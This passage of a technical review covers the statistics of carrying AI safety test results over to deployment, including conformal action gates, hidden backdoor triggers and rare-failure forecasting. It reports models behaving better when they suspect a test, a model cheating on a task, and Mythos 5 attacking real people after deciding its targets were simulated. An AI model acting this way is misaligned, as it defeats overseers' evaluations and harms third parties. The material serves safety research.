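Another approach caps how far inputs move. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) bounds the deployment error rate by p + rL, where r is the average distance test inputs would have to move to become deployment inputs, and L is the most the chance of an error can change per unit of distance. Unlike a cap on Γ, a cap on r allows entirely new inputs if they are close to old ones. The bound is less helpful for chatbots, because changing one word of a request can turn a harmless answer into a dangerous one, which makes L very large.

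The proof also has a gap, because it calculates L from the network alone. A content filter that always answers "harmless" ignores its input, so its L would be zero. The formula would imply that its error rate never rises, even if nearly all the new inputs are harmful. The bound needs the further assumption that the correct labels also change gradually as the inputs change. Gokavarapu and colleagues do assume that each input's correct label has the same probabilities in testing and deployment. They point out that without this assumption the bound needs an extra term, which nobody can identify from unlabeled deployment data.

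### Differences that the representation misses

Importance weighting can use much more detail than a request's language. An analyst can convert each text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and reweight the tests so that their representations match those of real traffic. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) examines what these representations leave out. A representation loses some of what a person would notice in a text, and it can't include facts outside the text, such as who wrote it. If these omitted variables affect failures and differ between tests and deployment, the reweighted estimate is biased.

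Lin and colleagues adapt a result from causal inference to show that the bias is at most

r × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

The data identify only σ (sigma) and ν (nu). σ is the typical error when predicting a test result from the representation. ν measures how uneven the weights are, and its minimum is 1, when no reweighting is needed. The other three are sensitivity parameters. C_Y measures how much of the remaining variation in results the omitted variables would explain, and can't exceed 1. C_D measures how much more uneven the weights would become if they accounted for the omitted variables, and has no upper limit. r (written as ρ in the original paper) measures how closely these two effects go together, and is also at most 1.

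Suppose a developer's reweighted failure rate is 0.3%, ν² is 1.2, and the representation is useless for predicting failures. Then σ is about 0.055 and σν is about 0.06. The claim that q is at most 1% holds if the product of the three sensitivity parameters is at most about 0.12. If C_D has no limit, the formula gives no useful upper bound on q.

Lin and colleagues find plausible values by building a richer representation, treating it as complete, and measuring how much the simpler one misses. An analyst without a richer representation can delete some features from the existing one and measure the effect. Masten and Poirier similarly left out age to judge how badly an unmeasured variable might bias their estimates. The method assumes that anything unmeasured matters no more than what the analyst left out, and the analyst can't test that with the data.

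Lin and colleagues ran their main experiment with GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students that the model had probably seen in training. They treated MATH as the test set and two sets of altered problems as deployment. One set changed only surface details such as the numbers, and the other also changed the logic. The standard reweighted estimate was too optimistic for both sets, and more so for the one with new logic. They then raised the product of the sensitivity parameters until the bound reached the model's true performance. This measures how strong the omitted variables were, but it doesn't show that an analyst without labels for the altered problems would have chosen a large enough value.

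A poor representation can also make the bound look better than it should. For any given sensitivity parameters, a lower ν gives a lower ceiling, even when ν is low because the representation missed the shift. For the problems with new logic, most of the simpler representations had a ν² close to 1 because they detected almost no difference from the originals. The representation from GPT-4.1 itself detected a much larger difference, and the omitted variables appeared weakest when it was used.

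In other experiments, Lin and colleagues trained models to do well in the worst case that the bound allows. They first used Amazon reviews with artificial labels and deleted features at random so that they knew the true sensitivity parameters. This training helped more when the omitted variables were stronger. They then tried sentences that people had rated for emotional tone, where the training and deployment sets differed in the tone the writer had intended. Performance improved most when the assumed product was about 0.8. For hate speech, with training on Reddit comments and deployment on the site Gab, the best value was about 0.06. Much larger values made the models worse.

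In the developer's example, a product of 0.06 would give a ceiling of 0.7% and a product of 0.8 would give 5.1%, so the choice matters a lot. Neither dataset is about dangerous advice, so the developer has no good reason to use either number.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction appears to avoid such choices because it works for any model and any distribution. It relies on how scores rank. Suppose an analyst has 99 past cases, each scored by how badly the model's prediction fits. If every ordering of those scores and the next one is equally likely, the next one has a 1% chance of being the highest, so a threshold set at the highest past score will fail about 1% of the time.

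Exchangeability is the condition that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. It holds for independent draws from one distribution, but usually not when past cases come from tests and the next one comes from a user. Cauchois and colleagues showed this on nine datasets, each randomly split 50 times. They built intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time, then reweighted the test cases to favor one end of the direction in which the inputs varied most. Even small shifts often made the intervals miss the true value more than 5% of the time, and some missed it far more often.

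Robust validation, the remedy Cauchois and colleagues propose, chooses a threshold that works for every distribution within a chosen divergence ρ of the test distribution. The calculation reduces to the same comparison of two groups as the KL ceiling. With ρ = 0.05, keeping the intervals' failure rate in deployment to at most 5% requires a threshold that fails on only about 0.8% of test cases, which makes the intervals wider. The guarantee holds only if the true shift is no larger than ρ. Cauchois and colleagues offer a way to estimate plausible shifts, but they describe it as heuristic. The coverage is also an average over all cases, so it could be much lower for one kind of case.

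*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses a conformal guarantee for AI agents that can send emails or transfer money. A judge scores each action the agent proposes, and a gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. Calibrating the threshold on known violations limits the share of violations the gate lets through. The guarantee needs no assumption about harmless actions, but the known violations must be exchangeable with those the agent will propose in deployment.

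One experiment tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 harmful ones. When Ray set the limit on missed violations at 5%, every judge's threshold blocked everything. Better judges wouldn't have helped, because each calibration used only half of the harmful instructions, 17 or 18. Even if a gate catches all n of its calibration examples, the lowest miss rate that can be certified is 1 in n + 1, which for 18 examples is 5.3%, still above the limit.

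The gate could meet a limit of 10%, but with one judge, Gemma 2 9B, it blocked 78% of the ordinary instructions while missing about 1% of the harmful ones. Lower limits need many more examples. A limit of one in 10,000 would take at least 9,999 known violations. If the 5% limit applies to a whole task with ten actions, the simplest method divides it by ten, and the resulting limit of 0.5% per action takes at least 199 known violations. Ray notes that calibrating on whole tasks avoids the division, though each example is then an entire task.

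A gate can also break exchangeability by changing what the agent does next. Ray reran 389 tasks with and without a gate that used a small judge. In 34 of them, an attack succeeded only without the gate, but in 5 it succeeded only with it. For a gate with a larger judge that blocked less often, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that gates create some attacks. If the agent samples its words at random, ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of these cases.

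Logs from an agent without a gate don't show how it would respond to being blocked. Two agents might behave identically until a gate blocks them, after which one stops and the other tries a new violation. Without the gate, their logs and the judge's scores would be the same, but the second agent would be harder to make safe. To distinguish them, the developer has to run both with the gate on. Ray therefore recommends such paired runs, and says that any certificate should identify the population its calibration examples came from.

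### Triggers that tests rarely contain

The largest gap between p and q arises when a model fails on inputs with one feature that is rare in tests and common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calls such a feature a trigger. A trigger can be a secret code, but it can also be an ordinary condition such as snow. A company might test a self-driving car almost entirely on dry roads and sell it to someone who lives where it snows most of the year.

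Srivastava proves a limit on what a tester can learn about such a model from its outputs alone. Let t be the trigger's share of test inputs, d its share of deployment inputs, and L the difference between the failure rates with and without the trigger. Srivastava compares a safe model with one that has a trigger but otherwise gives the same outputs. With probability (1 − t)^m, the trigger appears in none of m random tests, and the tester can't tell the models apart. Their failure rates in deployment differ by at least dL, so any estimate of q has an expected error of at least (dL/4)(1 − t)^m for at least one of the two models.

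This bound can be tightened. When the two models produce the same test results, the tester has to give the same estimate for both, so the two errors add up to at least dL. Their average is therefore at least dL/2, and the 4 in the formula can be replaced with a 2.

For example, suppose a trigger appears in one test input in 100,000 but in 10% of real requests, and always causes a failure. A developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 99% chance of never seeing it. In that case, the developer would correctly conclude that p is at most 0.3% (it is 0.001%), but q is 10%. By the sharper formula, any method of estimating q from these tests has an expected error of at least about 5 percentage points for one of the two models. The ceiling Γp is still valid, but only if Γ is at least 10,000.

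More tests help if the trigger isn't too rare. Srivastava calculates that 2,996 random tests have a 95% chance of including a trigger that appears in one test input out of 1,000. Testers can also search for triggers instead of sampling at random. A second theorem shows that searching can't help if the trigger is a random-looking set of inputs, because every request is then equally likely to hit it. But the theorem's lower bound on the error depends on t rather than d, so the bound is only about 0.00025 percentage points in the example. Real triggers may also have patterns that a skilled tester would notice.

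A deliberately hidden trigger can be much harder to find. Srivastava describes one based on a cryptographic function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Someone with the key can trigger the harmful behavior on every request, but testers without it would have practically no chance of triggering it. The argument fails if testers can compute the function themselves, because they could then construct a trigger.

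A model's internal activations could reveal a trigger that its outputs don't. A probe is a small classifier meant to detect from these activations whether the trigger is active. Estimating how often the trigger occurs in deployment is then the same problem as using a judge with known detection and false-alarm rates. The estimate requires a sample of real traffic, which isn't available before launch, and a measurement of the probe's accuracy on a trigger that may still be unknown.

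### Models that suspect a test

A model could also use signs of testing as a cue to behave well, as Bengio warned. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published findings from its tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

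That figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently. The model could have considered that it was being tested and dismissed the idea, or believed it and behaved the same way. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes between recognizing a test and acting differently because of it, and argues that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 contains little information about whether the model acted differently.

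Anthropic's report estimates how often a model's awareness of being tested influences its choices. In automated behavioral audits, an investigator examined the model's internal activations, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that this awareness appears to have influenced a specific choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But as cheema points out, the report gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect.

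Measuring the effect requires changing what the model believes while keeping the task the same. In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The results come from a single artificial environment, and peralice calls them very tentative. The 34% also comes from a test, so it isn't an estimate of how often Fable 5.2 cheats real users.

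Believing that a situation is a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unrelated to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

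Caps on input shift don't cover a model that behaves differently outside tests. They limit how the mixture of inputs can change and assume that the failure rate for each input stays the same. If the model responds to a cue that appears in every test, such as an obviously fictional company, the tests contain no inputs like the real ones that lack it, and any finite cap on Γ or ρ is false. If the cue lies outside the recorded input, the requests might be identical in both settings. The caps would then be true, but q could still be far above p. Lin and colleagues' bound fails for a similar reason, because it assumes that anything found in deployment has some chance of appearing in the tests. An unknown share δ can cover the change in behavior, but δ is 100% if the model can always recognize real use.

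A developer can instead add a second sensitivity parameter, k, for the largest factor by which the failure rate on any given input could rise outside tests. Then q is at most kΓp. With p at most 0.3%, this guarantees that q is at most 1% only if kΓ is at most 3.3. Telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark changed its cheating rate by a factor of about five. If k were five, the ceiling on q would be about 1.5% even if users' requests were exactly like the tests.

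The developer could also count only the tests in which the model showed no sign of suspecting a test. If 4% of 1,000 tests without a failure met that condition, 40 would remain, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to 7.2%. Those 40 would also have to resemble a random sample of users' requests, which is doubtful because the requests that arouse the least suspicion may also be the most routine. The model may also have suspected some of the 40 were tests without writing that down.

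## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

All the upper bounds on q depend on a bound on p, and 1,000 tests without a failure can't lower that bound below about 0.3%. A large service can have many failures even at much lower rates. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with one harmful prompt in 100 million. A million test prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred.

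Near misses may give some information about failures too rare to appear in tests, since two models may both pass every test even though one came much closer to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close each test query comes to causing harm and extrapolates from the closest ones.

### Extending a line from near misses

The method starts with each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response sampled from the model shows the harmful behavior. A developer can estimate this by running the query many times. If the harmful response is one fixed sentence, the developer can calculate it from the model's token probabilities instead. The next step converts each probability into a score:

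score = −ln(−ln(elicitation probability)).

The score rises with the probability and spreads out the very small values. The developer then ranks the queries by score. Among 1,000 test queries, the highest score marks roughly the top 1 in 1,000, and the tenth highest marks roughly the top 1 in 100. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores, fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it, and extend the line to the size of the deployment. The table shows an invented example.

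| Share of queries at least this risky | Elicitation probability | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 | Tests |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | Tests |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | −1.53 | Line |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | −0.83 | Line |

Each tenfold drop in the share of queries raises the score by 0.69, which halves the number of zeros in the elicitation probability, for example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is a 10% chance of causing harm, although no test query had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance. The same line gives the share of queries above any threshold. For example, it predicts that 1 in 10,000 queries have an elicitation probability above 1%. It can also give the chance of at least one harmful response when the model answers every query once. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be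 high even if no single query is very risky.

Even if the line is exactly right, 10% is the level that one query in 100,000 exceeds on average. The riskiest of 100,000 random queries has a 63% chance of exceeding it, so it isn't an upper limit. To find a level that, with 95% confidence, none of the 100,000 queries exceeds, the developer would have to extend the line to about 1 in 2 million, where the forecast is 39%.

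The argument for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws follows one of three families of distributions, including the Gumbel family, whose upper tail is nearly straight on this kind of plot. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel family because a language model's prediction error falls along a similar curve as training continues, and drawing more queries resembles training for longer. They present this as an intuition, not a proof.

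### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse harmful requests write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic they chose one harmful sentence and calculated its probability as a response to every query, for two Claude models and their base models. They then used a test set of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

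When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the worst-query tests, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the errors were below one order of magnitude, the rest must have averaged more than three, or a factor of thousands.

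The method beat a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, whose forecasts were usually too low and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues ran each of 10,000 queries 100 or 500 times on Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the responses contained a key piece of information. The method's average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, probably in part because a few hundred runs can't detect very small probabilities, which leaves less room for error.

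Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights. The queries were system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude overall, and 0.19 for questions where no test prompt had made the model favor the misaligned answer. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it does when it can act.

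None of the deployments was more than 1,000 times the size of its test set, because the researchers had to score every deployment query to check the forecasts. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same pool, so they did not test how accurate the forecasts are when users start asking different kinds of questions.

### Straight tails and missing queries

Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the forecast needs two strong assumptions even when the pool is the same. The tail has to stay straight all the way to the size of the deployment, and the test set has to include the riskiest kinds of query. Random sampling doesn't ensure the second, because 1,000 tests will probably miss a trick that one query in 10,000 uses, while 100,000 deployment queries will include it about ten times.

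Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on 85,601 real prompts that WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, marks as toxic. The risk score was the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the predicted one. Larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to forecast.

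These figures make the method look somewhat worse than it would in ordinary use. Each forecast used only 44 test prompts, and picking the worst deployment size for each model selects for large errors. An offensive first word is also a crude measure of harm. But the prompts came from real users, and nobody had planted a rare kind of attack among them.

Schwarzer and Niekum separate the forecast's error by cause. Some of the error is noise, because the riskiest of 1,000 random queries is rarely exactly the one-in-1,000 query. Apart from its scale, this noise has the same distribution for every model, and it usually pushes the forecast up. If the tail is perfectly straight and the deployment is 100 times the size of the test set, the average forecast is what one would expect for 4.6 times as many queries. That may be why only about a third of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low.

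Curvature can make the forecast too high or too low. If the scores followed a bell curve, a line through the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 points would put the 1-in-100,000 score at 4.6 standard deviations above the average, but the true value is 4.3. If the tail is heavier than the line predicts, the forecast is too low. Fitting the line to more than ten scores usually reduces the noise but makes curvature matter more, and a more flexible curve can help with curvature. The forecast is also too low when a risky kind of query is absent from the tests, and neither change to the fit helps with that.

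A developer can't correct the forecast just by multiplying it by a safety factor, because the error depends on the score and the size of the test set. On other WildChat scores, such as response length, the forecasts were mostly too high. For a score based on offensive words, the average forecast for the smallest Qwen3 model was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000, although the deployment was ten times as large as the test set both times.

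### A small shift can change the worst case

If users' queries differ from the test queries, the forecast has another source of error. Schwarzer and Niekum use an example with two ingredients to prove that this error can be large even when the overall difference between the two query distributions is small.

Suppose the share of test queries with a score above t is e^(−t), which gives a perfectly straight tail. One test query in a million then scores above 13.8. Deployment is the same, except that two queries in every million come from a new group that always scores above 23.8. The score exceeded by one query in a million is therefore at least 10 higher in deployment than in testing, at a level that only one test query in 22 billion would reach. Yet the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most about 0.00003, far below the limit of 0.05 used earlier to bound q. For a gap of any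 size, the divergence needed to produce it shrinks toward zero as the deployment grows, and so does the average distance the scores would have to move.

The divergence is an average over all queries, so two queries in a million barely affect it, even though they determine the worst case. A cap on Γ, the factor by which any kind of query can become more common, does limit the effect on the worst case. If Γ is 10, the share of deployment queries above any score is at most ten times the share in the tests. The developer can then forecast the worst of 100,000 deployment queries by extending the line to a million. In the invented example, this raises the forecast from 10% to 32%. Schwarzer and Niekum note that the result still isn't an upper confidence bound, because the line itself can be wrong.

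### Training a model to be forecastable

If a model's scores on common queries carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common queries can work. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

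A model could also become predictable by becoming uniformly dangerous. In one experiment without a safeguard against this, forecasts improved a lot, but the highest probability of a harmful response rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the training therefore blocks any adjustment that works by raising a prompt's risk score.

They tested this on a game in which a small Qwen3 model must keep a password secret. Optimized attacks made up 0.3% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually had none and a deployment set of 891 usually had some. On passwords not used in training, the typical forecast error fell from about 1.8 orders of magnitude to 0.3. Squared error improved by an average factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 when the model was trained simply to leak less. The highest leak probability also fell greatly.

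Results on real prompts were less impressive. In the first runs on toxic WildChat prompts, the training broke the models, and most of the replies that Schwarzer and Niekum checked consisted of asterisks. With a gentler version of the training, the model could still answer normally and the squared error fell by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error fell by a little under half. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

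The training needs risk scores for deployment-sized sets of prompts, which forecasting is supposed to avoid, so it makes most sense for a developer who will need many forecasts later. Schwarzer and Niekum also tested only the kinds of prompt they had trained on, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. A new kind of attack could invalidate the forecast, so a developer who relies on this training has to assume that the training prompts covered what users will try. A model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from a trained model with 4 billion parameters and found no leaks, compared with 388 leaks from the original model.

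### What remains without the straight line

A developer who doesn't trust the line can still use the scores. Suppose none of 1,000 random test queries has an elicitation probability above 1%. The same calculation as for clean tests then gives 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of all queries are above 1%, or about 300 in a deployment of 100,000. This bound requires correct elicitation probabilities and independent test queries from the deployment distribution, but no assumption about the shape of the tail.

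In the invented example, assuming a straight tail reduces the number of queries above 1% from 300 to 10 in every 100,000. The weaker bound also puts no limit on the failure rate for those 300 queries, so the model might fail on all of them every time.

Near misses don't lower the ceiling on the overall failure rate unless we assume that the forecast's line holds in the tail. As with repeated runs of the same scenarios, the model might always fail on a few queries that the tests missed, so without that assumption the ceiling stays at 0.3%.

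Suppose the developer wants to claim that at most 50 queries in 100,000 have an elicitation probability above 1%. The forecast is 10, so the claim can tolerate 40 more, or 0.04% of queries. If the tests missed a risky kind of query that makes up more than 0.04%, the claim is false. A random sample of 1,000 queries has a 67% chance of containing no example of a kind that makes up 0.04%, so the claim depends heavily on the test set having been lucky or well designed.

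The point forecast is still useful for decisions where a mistake does little harm. Jones and colleagues used it to choose which of two models should write attack prompts on a fixed budget, where the cheaper model could write more prompts. The forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time. Similar forecasts could help a developer decide which topics to test next, or warn that a model is getting closer to failure as new queries arrive after launch.

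A high forecast is a good reason to run more tests, which will show whether it was right. But developers shouldn't skip those tests just because a forecast is low, since the sample may be missing a kind of query that causes failures. A developer who reports a low forecast should also report the weaker bound and how the forecast changes when the line is fitted to 5 or 20 scores. With 100,000 scored queries, the developer could also use random sets of 1,000 to forecast the worst score among all 100,000, and publish the errors. This would test the line for failures as rare as 1 in 100,000, but not for rarer ones.

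### Sampling from an unsafe copy

The forecast also depends on accurate elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to estimate when they are tiny. If a query causes harm once in 10,000 responses, even a rough estimate needs tens of thousands of runs. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by using one fixed sentence as a stand-in for harm, but a model can word the same dangerous advice in many other ways.

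Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of runs with importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by altering its internal activations so that it refuses less often, and sample responses from the copy. Each harmful response then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

estimate = average of (harmful or not) × (probability under the original ÷ probability under the copy),

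where a harmful response counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0. Suppose the copy gives 200 harmful responses in 1,000, and each is 10,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate is 200/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 2 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 50,000 runs to expect a single harmful response.

This calculation needs no assumption about the shape of a tail, but the copy must be able to produce every harmful response that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing some of the original model's token probabilities into the copy's, or by switching back to the original after the first part of a response. The estimate is then right on average, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. If the original gives a certain type of harmful response once in 10,000 times and the copy gives it once in a million, a sample of 1,000 from the copy would almost certainly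 contain none. The estimate would then be too low, with no sign of the error in the sample. If one did appear, the estimate would be about 1,000 times too high.

Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 harmful queries. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them when it always chose its most likely next token, but to 74% at least once when it was randomly sampled 10,000 times per query. Importance sampling generally matched the estimates from those 10,000 samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The comparison left out queries for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful response. Some of the published estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, are far too small to check by ordinary sampling.

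Importance sampling reduces sampling error, but it can't correct a judge's mistakes, so false alarms still limit how low an estimate can go. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester usually can't apply it to a commercial model. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately producing many severe failures may be dangerous.

An estimate that is accurate for one query may be far off for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword each query in 25 ways, without trying to get past refusals. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful response from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the riskiest wording. A guarantee about users therefore still needs a random sample of the wordings they use.

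To predict the risk from unseen queries, Angell and colleagues used the observed distribution of elicitation probabilities without fitting a line to it. If a share F of test queries is at or below a threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries is above it is 1 − F^n. This worked well when they randomly divided 7,725 reworded queries into a test set and a deployment set. But the deployment set was only a little over twice as large, and rewordings of the same original could appear in both sets. If no test query is above the threshold, F is 1 and the formula gives a risk of zero. With 1,000 test queries, the lower confidence limit on F is then 99.7%, and using that limit instead gives a risk of almost 100% for 100,000 new queries.

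More precise elicitation probabilities could still improve the straight-line forecast, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests for a related sampling method. The forecast would then depend on the sampling method's assumptions, as well as on the assumptions that the tail is straight and the test set is representative.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for models whose weights are secret. It searches over prompts instead of responses. The method generates prompts by a fixed random procedure, keeps those with the most extreme responses, looks for similar prompts with even more extreme responses, and repeats. The overall probability is the product of the shares that pass each stage, so if a tenth pass each of four stages, it is 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 runs,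 Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long responses. The random procedure assembles prompts from tokens without regard to what people ask, and they warn that the probabilities are for comparing models, not for estimating how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

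## What went wrong with robustness certificates for image classifiers

Random tests and forecasts estimate how often a model fails, but an attacker looks for inputs that make it fail and uses only those. A certificate can cover attackers too, because it proves a property for every input in a specified set. Much of the research on certificates concerns image classifiers, where some certificates turned out to be false and others were true but didn't rule out the attacks people cared about.

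In 2013, researchers found that they could make a neural network mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) recounts a famous example in which a classifier labeled a panda as a gibbon. Many defenses followed, and stronger attacks broke most of them. Robustness certificates were meant to end this cycle by proving that no change to a particular image smaller than a certain radius alters the classifier's answer. If we treat the size of the change as a sensitivity parameter, the certified radius is a lower bound on the answer's breakdown point.

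The usual measure of size is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Each value is on a scale from 0 to 1, so a distance of 1 is enough to change one value from its minimum to its maximum, or 1,000 values by about 8 steps out of 255 each.

### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a way to certify large networks by adding noise. The method makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this "smoothed" classifier, not to the ordinary one inside it.

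Let p_A be the probability that the ordinary classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy. If there are only two possible answers, the certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

The proof considers the worst classifier that fits the votes. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the noisy copies of the old and new images still overlap, so the votes can't all change. The worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and its probability of giving the original answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, it falls from 99% to 88% at a distance of 0.58, and reaches 50% at 1.16, where the original answer loses its majority. The bound is tight if p_A is the only thing known about the classifier. Earlier proofs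 gave looser bounds, with smaller radii for the same votes.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies and use a lower confidence limit, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance that the certified radius is too large. If 99,000 of the copies agree, using this limit instead of the observed 99% reduces the radius from 1.163 to about 1.145. With only 100 copies, 99 of which agree, the radius falls to about 0.67.

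The 99.9% confidence level accounts only for the chance of drawing unrepresentative noise samples. The proof assumes that the noise is exactly normal and that the computer makes no rounding errors. Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that it also assumes the classifier's answer doesn't depend on earlier calls. A classifier that gives one answer to the first million calls and the opposite answer afterward could receive a false certificate.

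### Rounding errors

Most proofs about classifiers use real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits and round after each step. A computed radius can therefore be slightly larger than the true one. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for altered images within the certified radius that changed the classifier's answer.

They began with linear classifiers, which add up weighted pixel values and compare the total with a threshold. An exact formula gives the distance from any image to the nearest point where the answer changes, so the search should never have succeeded. They counted successes with two tests. The looser test accepted an altered image if its distance, computed with ordinary rounding, was within the radius. The stricter test accepted it only if the highest value the distance could have, allowing for rounding, was within the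 radius.

| Classifier | Success, looser test | Success, stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear support vector machines for pairs of handwritten digits (highest of 45) | 23% | 0.16% |
| Small neural network, trained normally | 16% | not tested |

The rate for random classifiers levels off at about half because rounding pushes the radius up about as often as down. Most of these violations matter little in practice. In one example, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 (with pixel values from 0 to 255) and the altered image of a digit was at a distance of 333.6087764918924.

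For each image, Jin and colleagues first found an altered version that fooled the neural network, then used a verification program to check whether that exact distance from the original was safe. The program wrongly approved it for 1,531 of 9,671 images, or 16%. This isn't the share of all the network's certificates that were false, because the test used only distances chosen to lie on the edge of what is safe. The program might make far fewer mistakes at other distances.

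They also report success rates of up to 21% against randomized smoothing. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result and object that the search seems to have counted a bare majority for the wrong answer as a success, and that trying many altered images makes a lucky success more likely. The data fit this explanation, since the 21% came from votes among only 100 noisy copies, and the highest rate with 10,000 copies was 4.8%.

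Subtracting a small, fixed safety margin from every radius is a sound fix for rounding errors only if someone has proved that the error can't exceed the margin. The errors are usually tiny, but they grow with the size and number of the values in a calculation, and in one extreme case they reached about 1,000. Jin and colleagues easily constructed a linear classifier with violations even after subtracting 0.1.

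Interval arithmetic can prove that a certified radius is valid despite rounding errors. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. With three digits, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. At each step the computer rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the true value stays between them, and the certificate uses the lower limit of the radius. This reduced the attack success rate on random linear classifiers to zero in both tests. The certified radius is slightly smaller because the certificate no longer assumes exact arithmetic.

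### A large error in a small example

Rounding can also make a certificate wrong by a wide margin. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that takes a single number between 0 and 1 as input. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around 0.82, but the smoothed classifier gave the opposite answer at 0, well inside that radius.

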